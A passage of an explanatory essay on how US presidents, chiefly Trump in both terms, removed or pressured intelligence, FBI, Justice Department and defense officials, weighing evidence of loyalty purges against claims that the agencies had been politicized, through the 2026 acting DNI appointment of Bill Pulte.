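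American presidents have less to fear from their deputies than dictators do. A president who loses power normally returns to private life, and no CIA director can take the presidency by leading a coup. In the worked example, a lower L favors the abler candidate. Egorov and Sonin treat the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an unusual case of a democracy starting a war after badly underestimating its cost. The mistake did not threaten the American political system the way disastrous wars have threatened dictatorships.

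The stakes can still rise for a president who fears impeachment or prosecution, but Nixon's appointments don't clearly show the effect. He chose the loyal Patrick Gray to lead the FBI before the Watergate arrests, so the cover-up can't explain that choice. James Schlesinger, whom he later chose to lead the CIA, was an able official.

Except when making acting appointments, presidents also have less freedom to choose, because the Senate votes on agency heads and most of the career officials below them already worked there when the president took office.

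Of the viziers model's terms, "betrayal" fits American government least well. In the model, a disloyal deputy deceives the ruler to help a rival take power. An American president may feel betrayed by an official who refuses an illegal order, testifies truthfully to Congress or resigns in protest. The refusals of Vernon Walters and Elliot Richardson during Watergate harmed Nixon and were good for the country. When a president chooses B over A, the public may therefore lose more than the 4 units of ability, because some of A's disloyalty would have protected the public.

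An article on Lawfare, a national security law site, applies the idea of coup-proofing to the US armed forces. It describes "stacking", in which a leader removes officers who might resist and promotes others for personal loyalty. According to the article, this almost inevitably makes the military worse at fighting foreign enemies. The removals of 2025 and 2026 may offer a test, but American officers remain subject to courts and to a Congress that the president doesn't control the way Saddam Hussein controlled Iraq's institutions. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the removals from changes in budgets, missions and technology, and the clearest measure of an army's ability is how it performs in a major war.

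## 2017 to 2024: Trump's first term and the dispute over who politicized the agencies

Between 2017 and 2020 President Donald Trump fired or pushed out the heads of the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. His critics said he was punishing officials who would not protect him. His supporters replied that the FBI had politicized itself first, by investigating his 2016 campaign on weak evidence. Official investigators examined both charges, and their findings gave each side some support.

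### James Comey

In early 2017 the FBI was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and any links to Trump's campaign. FBI director James Comey had told Trump privately that he was not personally under investigation, but would not say so in public. Special counsel Robert Mueller, who later took over the case, used interviews and officials' notes to reconstruct what happened next. The U.S. Department of Justice released his report in 2019.

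Trump asked several officials to help clear his name. In March he called Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA director, and asked whether Rogers could refute stories linking Trump to Russia. Rogers did not take this as an order, but he and his deputy signed a memo describing the call and put it in a safe.

At a Senate hearing on May 3, Comey again declined to say that Trump was not under investigation. Two days later Trump told a few advisers and relatives over dinner that he wanted to fire Comey, and dictated a dismissal letter to his aide Stephen Miller. On May 8 he told senior staff that the decision was final. Don McGahn, the White House counsel, tried to slow him down by suggesting that he consult the Justice Department. Attorney General Jeff Sessions and his deputy, Rod Rosenstein, were also critical of Comey, so Trump asked Rosenstein for a memo. "Put the Russia stuff in the memo," he said,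 according to a Justice Department official's notes. Rosenstein left Russia out and criticized Comey's handling of an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails.

On May 9, 2017, the White House announced that Trump had fired FBI Director James Comey on the Justice Department's "clear recommendations". That night the White House press office wanted to say the firing was Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein's idea, and Rosenstein told colleagues he would not help put out a "false story". Two days later Trump told NBC that he would have fired Comey regardless of any recommendation, and that he had been thinking about "this Russia thing".

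Mueller concluded that the original explanation for Comey's firing was a pretext. He found substantial evidence that Comey's refusal to clear Trump publicly had triggered it, but he was less sure of Trump's deeper motive. Trump had asked Comey for loyalty at a private dinner in January, and a thorough investigation could have turned up facts that embarrassed Trump or worse. But Trump had also complained that suspicion about Russia was hurting his dealings with foreign leaders. Mueller did not find that Trump had fired Comey to cover up a conspiracy with Russia.

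If Trump hoped to end the investigation by firing Comey, he failed. Steve Bannon, his chief strategist, had warned him that he could fire the FBI director but not the FBI. Eight days after the firing, Rosenstein appointed Mueller as special counsel to continue the investigation. In June, Trump told McGahn to have Mueller removed. McGahn feared another Saturday Night Massacre, so he did not carry out the order and prepared to resign. Trump then dropped the matter.

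Trump also put pressure on Sessions while keeping him in the job. He demanded Sessions's resignation on the day Mueller was appointed, then kept the signed letter for twelve days. Reince Priebus, the White House chief of staff, called the letter a "shock collar".

### Andrew McCabe

Comey's deputy, Andrew McCabe, became acting director and approved an investigation into whether Trump had obstructed justice. The day after Comey's dismissal, Trump asked McCabe whom he had voted for. Trump publicly accused McCabe of a conflict of interest because McCabe's wife had accepted donations from a Clinton ally when she ran for the Virginia Senate. Sessions fired McCabe in March 2018, 26 hours before he was due to retire.

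The official reason for firing McCabe was serious, and outsiders could check it. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Report of Investigation of Certain Allegations* found that McCabe had authorized aides to tell the *Wall Street Journal* about his call with a senior Justice Department official, then "lacked candor" about doing so four times, three of them under oath. The leak confirmed, days before the 2016 election, that the FBI was investigating the Clinton Foundation, so it hardly helped Clinton. The inspector general thought McCabe had done it for his own benefit, after an article questioned his impartiality. Prosecutors took the matter to a grand jury but never charged him.

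McCabe sued, calling the inspector general's report a pretext. Internal correspondence suggested a rush to remove him under White House pressure, according to Michigan Public's *Fired FBI official Andrew McCabe wins retirement benefits and back pay* (2021). The Justice Department settled in 2021, under President Joe Biden, after a judge allowed McCabe's lawyers to seek testimony from Sessions and others. The department admitted no wrongdoing but rescinded the dismissal and restored McCabe's pension, including about $200,000 in missed payments, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Ex-FBI leader Andrew McCabe wins back pension in Justice Department settlement* (2021).

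The settlement did not overturn the inspector general's findings. Those findings might have justified firing McCabe under any president, but they don't explain why he was fired so quickly.

### Four removals and four acting successors

Trump gave less explanation for the main removals of 2019 and 2020.

| Official | What Trump said at the time | Likely reason, from reports and events | Who took over |
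|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence, July 2019 | Thanked him for his service | Coats had contradicted Trump on Russia and North Korea | Joseph Maguire, acting |
| Joseph Maguire, acting DNI, February 2020 | Named a successor | Maguire had defended an aide who briefed Congress on Russia | Richard Grenell, acting |
| Michael Atkinson, inspector general for the intelligence agencies, April 2020 | He no longer had full confidence in Atkinson | Atkinson had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment | Thomas Monheim, acting |
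| Mark Esper, defense secretary, November 2020 | Esper was "terminated" | Esper had publicly opposed sending active-duty troops against protesters | Christopher Miller, acting |

Coats had told Congress that North Korea was unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons. He had also refused Trump's 2017 request to deny publicly that there was any link with Russia (The Christian Science Monitor's *Intelligence director, often at odds with Trump, resigns*). Trump chose John Ratcliffe, a Republican congressman, to replace Coats, and was reportedly thrilled by how Ratcliffe had scolded Mueller at a hearing the week before (MPR News' *Dan Coats, who challenged President Trump, is leaving top intelligence job* (2019)). Ratcliffe withdrew within days because senators doubted his experience. By law, Coats's deputy, the career intelligence officer Sue Gordon, should have become acting director, but Trump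 did not want her and she resigned. Maguire, a retired admiral, became acting director instead.

Maguire lasted six months as acting director of national intelligence. In February 2020 his aide Shelby Pierson told the House Intelligence Committee that Russia had "developed a preference" for Trump. Trump heard about the briefing from a Republican ally and gave Maguire what VOA, citing the *Washington Post*, called a "dressing down". Walcott (2020) pointed out in *Time* that FBI director Christopher Wray had recently said in public that Russia was meddling in the election. Wray kept his job. Trump apparently objected to Pierson saying whom the Russians wanted to win. Some officials later told reporters that she had overstated the intelligence, but if so, correcting her would have been a better response than replacing Maguire.

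Trump's motive is easier to infer in Atkinson's case, because the day after removing him, Trump complained that Atkinson had taken a "fake report" to Congress. Trump had to give Congress 30 days' notice of the removal, but he put Atkinson on leave immediately, so the notice period did not protect him.

Three senior Pentagon civilians left within a day of Esper's dismissal, and Trump loyalists replaced them. All three were political appointees whom a new secretary might have replaced anyway, but Trump had only ten weeks left in office, so policy is an unlikely explanation for the turnover.

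### Grenell's three months

Grenell was the US ambassador to Germany and an outspoken defender of Trump, and he had never worked in an intelligence agency. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 allows a president to fill most vacant posts temporarily with the previous official's deputy, a senior employee of the same agency, or anyone the Senate has confirmed for another job. Grenell qualified because the Senate had confirmed him as an ambassador. As acting DNI, he also did not have to meet the job's expertise requirement. An acting official can usually stay for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is before the Senate.

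In May 2020 Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, declassified a list of Obama administration officials who had asked for the identity of an American mentioned in intelligence reports. The American was Michael Flynn, later Trump's first national security adviser. Trump's supporters treated the list as evidence of political spying, but a federal prosecutor's review ended without charges.

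Trump nominated Ratcliffe again nine days after choosing Grenell. The Senate confirmed him in May, 49 to 44, although his experience had changed little since 2019. Grenell's acting appointment had probably weakened the senators' bargaining position, because rejecting Ratcliffe could mean keeping Grenell.

### January 3, 2021

After losing the November 2020 election, Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his false claims of fraud. Attorney General William Barr said publicly that the department had found no fraud large enough to change the result, and left office on December 23. Trump then pressed the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, almost every day. The Democratic majority of the Senate Judiciary Committee counted at least nine calls and meetings with one or both of them.

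Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the department's civil division, was willing to help. He wanted to tell Georgia officials in a letter that the department had identified significant concerns about the election there, an unsupported claim, according to the ABA Journal's *Justice Department lawyers threatened mass resignations if Trump appointed loyalist*. Rosen and Donoghue refused. Clark then told Rosen that Trump had offered him Rosen's job, and that he would turn it down if Rosen agreed to the letter.

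On January 3, three days before Congress was due to count the electoral votes, Trump met them all in the Oval Office. Donoghue had already called the department's other senior officials, who agreed to resign if Trump appointed Clark. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, and his deputy threatened to resign too (Talking Points Memo's *Senate Drops Report On Trump's Use Of DOJ To Stay In Power*). Cipollone called the plan a "murder-suicide pact" because the first resignations would probably lead to more. After about three hours, Trump dropped the plan.

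Trump could legally have made Clark acting attorney general, and nobody in the room had the power to stop him. Clark could then have signed the letter by himself. But the letter would help Trump only if state legislators and the public believed it. Steven Engel, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, later testified that he had told Trump nobody would read it, and that people would see only that Trump had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks to find someone who would sign.

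The officials could threaten to resign only because Clark's attempt to bargain with Rosen alerted them to the plan in time. They also agreed on the threat beforehand, whereas in the Saturday Night Massacre officials refused one at a time until the third in line carried out the order. Trump knew that Clark would have almost no senior staff, and he had 17 days left to find replacements. The threat was also stronger because many of the officials making it were his own appointees, whom he could not easily dismiss as Democrats. It would have been much weaker against a secret order that a few willing people could carry out.

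The lawyers did not protect everyone. They tried to talk Trump out of firing Byung Pak, the US attorney in Atlanta, whom he blamed for doing too little about claims of election fraud, but Pak resigned under pressure the next day. Trump bypassed the normal line of succession to replace him with Bobby Christine, who he believed would "do something".

Republicans on the committee stressed that Trump never carried out the plan and had "listened to his advisors" (Good Morning America (2021)). That fairly describes how the meeting ended, but White House phone logs from that afternoon already listed Clark as the acting attorney general, which suggests the plan was well advanced when the lawyers arrived.

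### The charge against the FBI

Trump's supporters cited their own example of politicization: Crossfire Hurricane, the FBI's investigation of links between his campaign and Russia. The FBI opened it in July 2016, after a friendly government reported that a campaign adviser had spoken of Russian offers to release material damaging to Clinton. In October, the FBI obtained a FISA warrant to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, and later renewed it three times.

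Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, told the Senate in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (2019) that the FBI had enough evidence to open its Trump campaign investigation under the bureau's rules, which set a low bar. After reviewing more than a million documents, his office found no written evidence or testimony showing that political bias had influenced the decision. But a single FBI assistant director could open an investigation touching a presidential campaign without consulting the Justice Department, and Horowitz wanted to change that.

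Horowitz was far more critical of the warrants to surveil Page. FBI lawyers had considered the evidence against Page a "close call" until the bureau received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer working for Clinton's side. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on those reports, but agents left it out of all three renewal applications. They also failed to tell the court that Page had given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. Horowitz counted seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and a total of seventeen by the last. He found no proof that the case agents had intended to mislead the court, but they gave him no satisfactory explanation for the errors.

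Conservative critics thought Horowitz had been too generous to the FBI. von Spakovsky, Malcolm and Stimson (2019), in *IG's Report Reveals 4 Spurious Allegations as Basis for FBI Spying*, called each of the seventeen errors inexcusable. Barr said the FBI had acted on "the thinnest of suspicions", according to the encyclopedia article *Durham special counsel investigation*. On the other side, emptywheel, in *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019), agreed that the applications had significant errors but argued that Horowitz's report contained errors of the same kind.

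Barr had already assigned John Durham, a federal prosecutor, to investigate how the case began. After four years, Durham reported in May 2023 that the FBI had no "actual evidence of collusion" when it opened the case, and that its officials had ignored or explained away evidence that didn't fit (Axios' *Special counsel Durham blasts FBI's Trump-Russia investigation* (2023)). He thought the bureau had relied on raw, unconfirmed intelligence and should not have gone straight to a full investigation. But he did not conclude that it should have done nothing (Czopek's *Durham report criticized elements of FBI's investigation* (2023)). The FBI replied that it had already made dozens of corrections.

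Malcolm, Stimson and Smith (2023), in *Durham's Damning Report Assails FBI Leadership, Media*, read Durham's report as proof that FBI leaders had willingly broken their own rules. Skeptics pointed to Durham's record in court. His only conviction was of Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer who received probation for altering an email used in the last renewal of the Page surveillance warrant. Juries acquitted the other two defendants, neither of whom worked for the FBI (The Christian Science Monitor's *Durham report criticizes FBI role in Trump-Russia probe*).

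Some people on the case clearly disliked Trump. Clinesmith wrote "Viva le resistance" in a text message after the election. In August 2016, when a colleague asked whether Trump would become president, Peter Strzok, who helped lead the investigation, assured her that "we'll stop it." Yet the FBI kept the investigation secret until after the election, and Comey announced eleven days before the election that the bureau was reopening the Clinton email case. Officials using the FBI to defeat Trump would probably have publicized the investigation and kept quiet about the Clinton case.

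Some of the carelessness was also normal for the FBI. When Horowitz's auditors checked 25 unrelated surveillance applications in 2020, they found apparent errors or unsupported facts in every one, although most were minor. The omissions about Page were more serious, and they consistently made the case against him look stronger. This pattern resembles the unconscious slanting that Pillar described at the CIA. The evidence for a deliberate plot by the FBI's leaders is much weaker.

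### What each side learned about personnel

Mueller concluded that Trump's attempts to influence the Russia investigation had mostly failed because the people around him declined to carry out his orders. Trump's critics took this as a reason to protect people who refuse such orders. In 2022 Congress required presidents to give detailed reasons for removing an inspector general, and in 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule strengthening career officials' job protections.

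Trump's supporters saw the same refusals as officials overruling an elected president. Many of those officials were Trump's own choices, including Sessions, Rosenstein, McGahn and Esper, so firing holdovers would not have solved the problem. After the Senate acquitted Trump in his first impeachment trial, he told aides to find and remove officials who weren't defending his interests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). He put John McEntee, a former personal aide, in charge of White House personnel, and McEntee's staff questioned appointees about their support for Trump. An October 2020 order known as Schedule F would have made many career officials easier to fire, but Biden revoked it.

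Plans for a second term called for screening appointees before the inauguration. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, which McEntee advised, built a database of screened candidates and trained them for government jobs. Its policy book also proposed abolishing the FBI director's ten-year term. Trump disowned the project during the 2024 campaign, but in a 2023 video he had promised to restore Schedule F and "clean out all of the corrupt actors" in the national security and intelligence agencies. If he had filled the Justice Department's senior posts with screened loyalists in his first term, he would have had far fewer resignations to fear on January 3, 2021.

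## 2025 and 2026: Removals at the intelligence agencies and the FBI

Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025, and this time his administration removed career officials as well as agency heads. By the end of 2026 it had replaced the directors of the NSA and the DIA, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, fired dozens of people at the FBI and cut the DNI's staff by about half. Officials occasionally said loyalty was the reason, but more often they gave no reason or said they were ending waste and political bias.

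| Official and date | Post | Stated reason | Reported reason | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Haugh and Wendy Noble, April 2025 | NSA director and deputy director | None | An activist had told Trump they were disloyal | William Hartman, acting director |
| Michael Collins and Maria Langan-Riekhof, May 2025 | Acting chair and deputy, National Intelligence Council | To end the politicization of intelligence | The council had contradicted Trump on Venezuela | None named with the firings |
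| Brian Driscoll, August 2025 | Senior FBI official, earlier its acting director | The president's constitutional powers | He had resisted removing agents | Kash Patel had led the FBI since February |
| Jeffrey Kruse, August 2025 | DIA director | None | The DIA had contradicted Trump on Iran | Christine Bordine, acting |
| Tulsi Gabbard, June 2026 (resigned) | Director of National Intelligence | Her husband's cancer | Trump had nearly fired her in April | Bill Pulte, acting |
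| Sean Cairncross, November 2026 | National cyber director | None | A White House aide thought he lacked credentials | Kirsten Davies, acting |

### Haugh and Noble

Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who had run the NSA and US Cyber Command for about a year, on the night of April 3, 2025. Haugh's civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, lost her post the same night. The day before, Trump had met Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with no government job, who urged him to dismiss several members of the National Security Council staff. Those dismissals came before the removals at the NSA. The White House and the Pentagon did not explain why Haugh and Noble were removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump fires head of NSA and Cyber Command*.

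Loomer wrote that the two had been "disloyal to President Trump" and thanked him for reading her "vetting materials". Her evidence was that they had risen under Joe Biden and that General Mark Milley, whom Trump had accused of treason, had picked Haugh. But Myre's *Trump fires National Security Agency chief Gen. Timothy Haugh* (2025) points out that recommending officers for senior posts was part of Milley's job as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel who later served under George W. Bush, said in PBS News' *Trump abruptly shakes up NSA leadership amid pressure from right-wing activist* (2025) that officers reach the top of these agencies only if administrations of both parties promote them. Treating promotion under Biden as evidence of disloyalty would therefore implicate most of the country's senior officers.

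Trump admitted that Loomer had made recommendations, but said he listened to everybody and then decided for himself. The timing makes her influence likely, though Trump's reason is unproven. Otherwise the case looks much like a loyalty purge, because no known investigation or warning came first, there was no public policy dispute, and Noble was removed too. The choice of successor is evidence against a loyalty purge, since Lieutenant General William Hartman was a career officer who was already Haugh's deputy at Cyber Command and would have looked qualified to anyone.

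### The National Intelligence Council

The National Intelligence Council writes assessments that combine the views of all the intelligence agencies. In the spring of 2025 it studied Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Trump had claimed that the gang was invading the United States under the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and used this claim to justify deporting Venezuelans. The council found that Maduro was not directing the gang, which weakened the government's position in court.

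According to Curlee and Feinberg (2026), Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, then pressed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. Collins refused. In May, a week after a declassified version came out, Gabbard fired him and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had worked in intelligence for more than 25 years. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, the hostile account of the DNI's office from which these details come, was written by a former CIA analyst and a former FBI agent.

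Gabbard's office said it was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025). It also said the two officials opposed Trump, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025). An official who slants analysis against a president deserves to be fired, but the Venezuela assessment is poor evidence of slanting, because the council kept its finding under pressure to change it.

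This is the clearest loyalty purge at the intelligence agencies, because Gabbard's own office cited opposition to the president. It fits Rovner's theory of why leaders press analysts, although here the administration had to persuade judges as well as the public.

### Jeffrey Kruse

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump said the strikes had "completely obliterated" them. A leaked early assessment by the DIA found only limited damage. On August 22 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. According to CBS News' *Three-star general Jeffrey Kruse ousted as Defense Intelligence Agency director*, a senior defense official said only that Kruse would "no longer serve as DIA Director". Kruse's deputy, Christine Bordine, became acting director.

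It is plausible but unproven that Hegseth was punishing Kruse for the assessment, as many people assumed. One reason for doubt is that two months had passed since the leak. Another is that Hegseth also removed two admirals that day, the heads of the Navy Reserve and of naval special warfare, whose commands do not assess bomb damage. The officers said they did not know why they had lost their jobs, according to a Reuters report relayed in NE Herald's *Trump fires US Defence Intelligence chief after Iran assessment contradicts claim*.

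Hegseth also let Kruse's deputy take over instead of bringing in a loyalist. But even if the assessment had nothing to do with his decision to remove Kruse, DIA analysts had reason to think it did, and that alone could encourage indirect politicization.

### Security clearances

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the security clearances of 50 former officials. Most had signed a public letter in October 2020, just before the presidential election, suggesting that emails from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, looked like a Russian operation. Many of the emails proved to be genuine, and in his order Trump accused the signers of interfering in the election. The letter was a serious misjudgment, but the signers had already left government. The main effect of the order was that some of them lost contract work and serving officials were warned.

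In April 2025 Trump revoked the security clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 and had called that year's election secure. He also ordered an investigation of Krebs. Trump could not fire Krebs, who worked at a private company, SentinelOne, but he suspended clearances there, which could threaten the company's government business. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

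Gabbard used the same power against serving officers. In February 2025 she ordered the agencies to fire more than 100 people over what she called sexually explicit messages in an NSA chat system. Curlee and Feinberg describe the same people as transgender officers who lost their jobs for taking part in a group chat. In August she revoked another 37 clearances, including one held by someone working undercover, and accused the holders of politicizing or leaking intelligence.

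One of the CIA's most senior Russia experts lost her clearance that month. The Washington Post reported that she had worked grueling hours to prepare Trump's team for his meeting with Vladimir Putin in Alaska on August 15. Four days later, the CIA's security office told her that her clearance had been revoked, which in effect ended her 29-year career. The revocation required no finding that she had done her job badly. It happened even though she was about to leave for a prestigious post in Europe that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, had approved. Ratcliffe was a Trump appointee and had been one of his strongest defenders in Congress.

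### The FBI

The FBI firings began before the bureau had a confirmed director. On January 31, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general and previously one of Trump's defense lawyers, told the acting FBI director, Brian Driscoll, to remove eight senior officials. Bove wrote that the Justice Department's leaders could not trust them to carry out the president's agenda faithfully. He also asked for the names of everyone who had worked on cases about the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, a group of thousands. Driscoll at first sent employee numbers instead of names.

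Kash Patel, a longtime Trump ally, became FBI director in February. At his confirmation hearing, he had promised that the FBI would not fire anyone over the cases they had worked on. In August he fired Driscoll, Washington field office head Steven Jensen, and several others. The dismissal letters were short and cited the president's constitutional powers.

Driscoll, Jensen and Spencer Evans, who had led the Las Vegas office, sued in September 2025. According to their complaint, Patel told Driscoll that Patel's own job depended on firing agents who had worked on the criminal cases against Trump, and that the firings were probably illegal. This is one side's account of a private conversation. Patel told senators that month that the FBI dismissed only people who had failed in their duties.

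Also in September, the FBI fired more than a dozen agents who had been photographed kneeling during a racial justice protest in Washington in 2020. The agents said they had knelt to calm a hostile crowd. Twelve of them sued in December.

The administration argued that the FBI had already become a political weapon. Agents had searched Trump's home and helped build two federal prosecutions of him, and Inspector General Michael Horowitz had found serious failures in the earlier surveillance of Carter Page. A new director may reasonably discipline the people responsible for such failures. But agents do not usually choose their cases, and working on a case is not evidence of mishandling it.

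The firings at the FBI meet more of the criteria for a loyalty purge than those at the NSA or DIA. Bove gave distrust as the reason for the first eight firings, and the removals reached well below the bureau's leadership. The plaintiffs allege that Patel was acting on orders from the White House, but this remains unproven.

### Investigations and prosecutions of former officials

On September 20, 2025, Trump publicly urged Attorney General Pam Bondi to act against former FBI director James Comey and two Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and New York attorney general Letitia James. The chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia had just left under pressure after doubting the evidence. The administration replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, one of Trump's former personal lawyers, who had never prosecuted a case. Five days after Trump's post, she obtained an indictment of Comey for allegedly lying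 to the Senate in 2020 and obstructing its inquiry. James was indicted for mortgage fraud in October.

In November a federal judge dismissed both indictments because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, and the Justice Department appealed. Two grand juries then declined to indict James again. Comey and James had still needed defense lawyers for months. Because the judge did not dismiss the cases for weak evidence, a lawfully appointed prosecutor could have taken them further.

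Trump clearly disliked John Bolton, his former national security adviser and now a critic, but the case against Bolton is harder to dismiss as revenge. A grand jury in Maryland indicted him in October 2025 on 18 counts of keeping or sharing national defense information, and he pleaded not guilty. Career prosecutors worked on the investigation, which had begun years earlier and made progress under Biden.

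Prosecutors also investigated John Brennan, who was CIA director when the agencies assessed Russian interference in the 2016 election, and issued subpoenas in November 2025. Brennan denied wrongdoing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that Trump has long claimed intelligence officials used that assessment to undermine him.

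These cases did not remove anyone from office, but a serving official could see that a dispute with Trump might lead to criminal charges years later.

### Gabbard's resignation

Gabbard had carried out much of this campaign, but her own position was weak. She opposed war with Iran, and in June 2025 Trump said she was "wrong" about whether Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In January 2026 she joined an FBI search in which agents seized more than 650 boxes of 2020 election records in Fulton County, Georgia, although Congress had never given her office authority over domestic elections. Accounts differ on who told her to go.

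After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Kent, who by then ran the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned and said Iran had posed no imminent threat. When lawmakers asked Gabbard in March whether it had, she answered that only the president could decide what counted as an imminent threat. The DNI's main duty is to give the president independent judgments on such questions.

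Trump nearly fired Tulsi Gabbard in April, but his longtime adviser Roger Stone talked him out of it, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence*. In May she announced she would leave at the end of June because her husband had a rare bone cancer. Nothing suggests that this reason was false, so her departure should not count as a removal, even though Trump might well have fired her later.

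### Pulte's appointment

Trump first said Gabbard's deputy, Aaron Lukas, would become acting director, but in early June he chose Bill Pulte instead. Pulte ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage market, and had no intelligence experience and no security clearance. Like Richard Grenell in 2020, he could serve as acting director because the Senate had already confirmed him for a different job. When a reporter asked whether Pulte had the right experience, Trump said he did because he was "smart", according to CBS News' *Trump says Bill Pulte won't be director of national intelligence permanently*.

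Pulte's critics worried most about his record at the housing agency. He had used its access to mortgage records to accuse James, Schiff and two other prominent Trump opponents of mortgage fraud, and had asked prosecutors to investigate. Such requests normally come from the agency's inspector general. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, began investigating whether he had misused his authority, which he denied. According to Curlee and Feinberg, by July 2026 his accusations had led to charges only against James, and that case had been dismissed.

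Axios' *Scoop* reported that, according to a senior administration official, Pulte got the intelligence job by promising Trump that he would fire more of the DNI's staff, mainly people who could not succeed at other agencies and alleged "deep state" officials who favored Democrats. On June 9 Pulte called Gabbard and told her it was her last day. She said she needed to hear that from Trump, who let her choose June 19 as her last day instead.

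Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that an acting director was "less shackled" and had "more power" for a limited time. He was using the period before a confirmation to make changes that a nominee might have had to defend at a hearing.

### The revolt in Congress

Pulte's appointment came as Congress was about to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect those foreigners' messages with Americans, and officials can search the results for an American's name. A DNI who wanted to spy on domestic opponents would find this power useful.

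Every Senate Democrat except John Fetterman voted against moving forward, including some who had supported renewal, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). Lawmakers also rejected a three-week extension, and Section 702 expired in June. Senate Republican leader John Thune had said the country did not need a "weaponized" DNI. He blamed the timing of Trump's announcement for derailing the renewal but also called the Democrats' refusal irresponsible.

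Under this pressure, Trump nominated Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, for the permanent job. Clayton was an experienced lawyer who had run the Securities and Exchange Commission, but he had not made his career in intelligence. Senators planned to confirm him quickly to limit Pulte's time in charge. Hours before Clayton's hearing, Trump canceled it and told him not to appear. Trump said Pulte would stay until the Senate confirmed James McDonald, his choice to replace Clayton in Manhattan.

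The hearing finally took place on July 15. Clayton would not say that Biden had won the 2020 election, only that Congress had certified him as the winner. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had earlier praised Clayton but now said he was very disappointed. The committee approved Clayton 9 to 8, and on July 28 the full Senate confirmed him 51 to 47, with the parties on opposite sides. Senators were still working to renew Section 702.

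Congress had found a way to penalize Trump for an acting appointment, which probably got it a permanent nominee sooner. But it had to give up a surveillance power that many of its members considered essential, and Pulte still ran the office for almost six weeks.

### About 50 removals, or hundreds?

Early reports of how many people Pulte removed ranged from about 50 to several hundred. The figures mostly describe different groups at different times.

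| Date | What the figure describes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The DNI's staff when Trump returned | About 2,000 |
| Mid-June 2026 | The staff when Gabbard left | About 1,300 |
| June 18–22, 2026 | Counterterrorism staff on a proposed dismissal list | 300 or 400, in different reports |
| June 23, 2026 | People removed since Pulte took over | 51 |
| July 23, 2026 | People who had left since June 1, including some under Gabbard | About 200 |
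| November 2026 | The remaining staff | Fewer than 1,000 |

The first reports of "hundreds" of firings described a plan. According to Outside the Beltway's *Hundreds Purged From Office of Director of National Intelligence* (2026), NBC News learned that Pulte had told staff to identify 400 people to fire from the National Counterterrorism Center. He gave the order the night before he took office. Most of those firings did not happen, and Pulte instead visited the center and praised its staff.

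The figure of about 50 covers Pulte's removals up to June 23. He fired six people and sent 45 career officers back to the CIA and other agencies that had lent them to the DNI, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. The 45 still had government jobs. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes described all six people fired as Gabbard's political appointees in *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*, whereas CBS News counted some career staff among them.

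More rounds followed, and by late July the total had reached the hundreds. The Philadelphia Inquirer's figure of about 200 came from data the administration gave Congress, and again, most of these people had returned to their home agencies. On July 28, hours before the Senate confirmed Clayton, Pulte announced a fifth round and a 30 percent reduction in staff (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If he was counting from the staff of 1,300 that Gabbard left, the cut would bring it to about 910, which fits the November figure.

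### Downsizing or a purge?

The case for a smaller office is reasonable, and Trump's allies are not the only people who make it. Gabbard called the office "bloated and inefficient" when she announced her own cuts in August 2025, and estimated that they would save $700 million a year (CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%*). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a limit of 650 full-time employees (MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*). Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepted that some cuts could be responsible. John Sipher, a former CIA station chief and a critic of the office's political interference, wanted to dismantle it (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

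Some evidence also suggests that Pulte made the first cuts with care. A source told CBS News that the people he removed had either no tasks or outdated ones. Another source told Lillis and colleagues that Pulte was consulting career officials. A Republican Senate staffer said Pulte's willingness to "gut the bureaucracy" was what Republicans liked about him.

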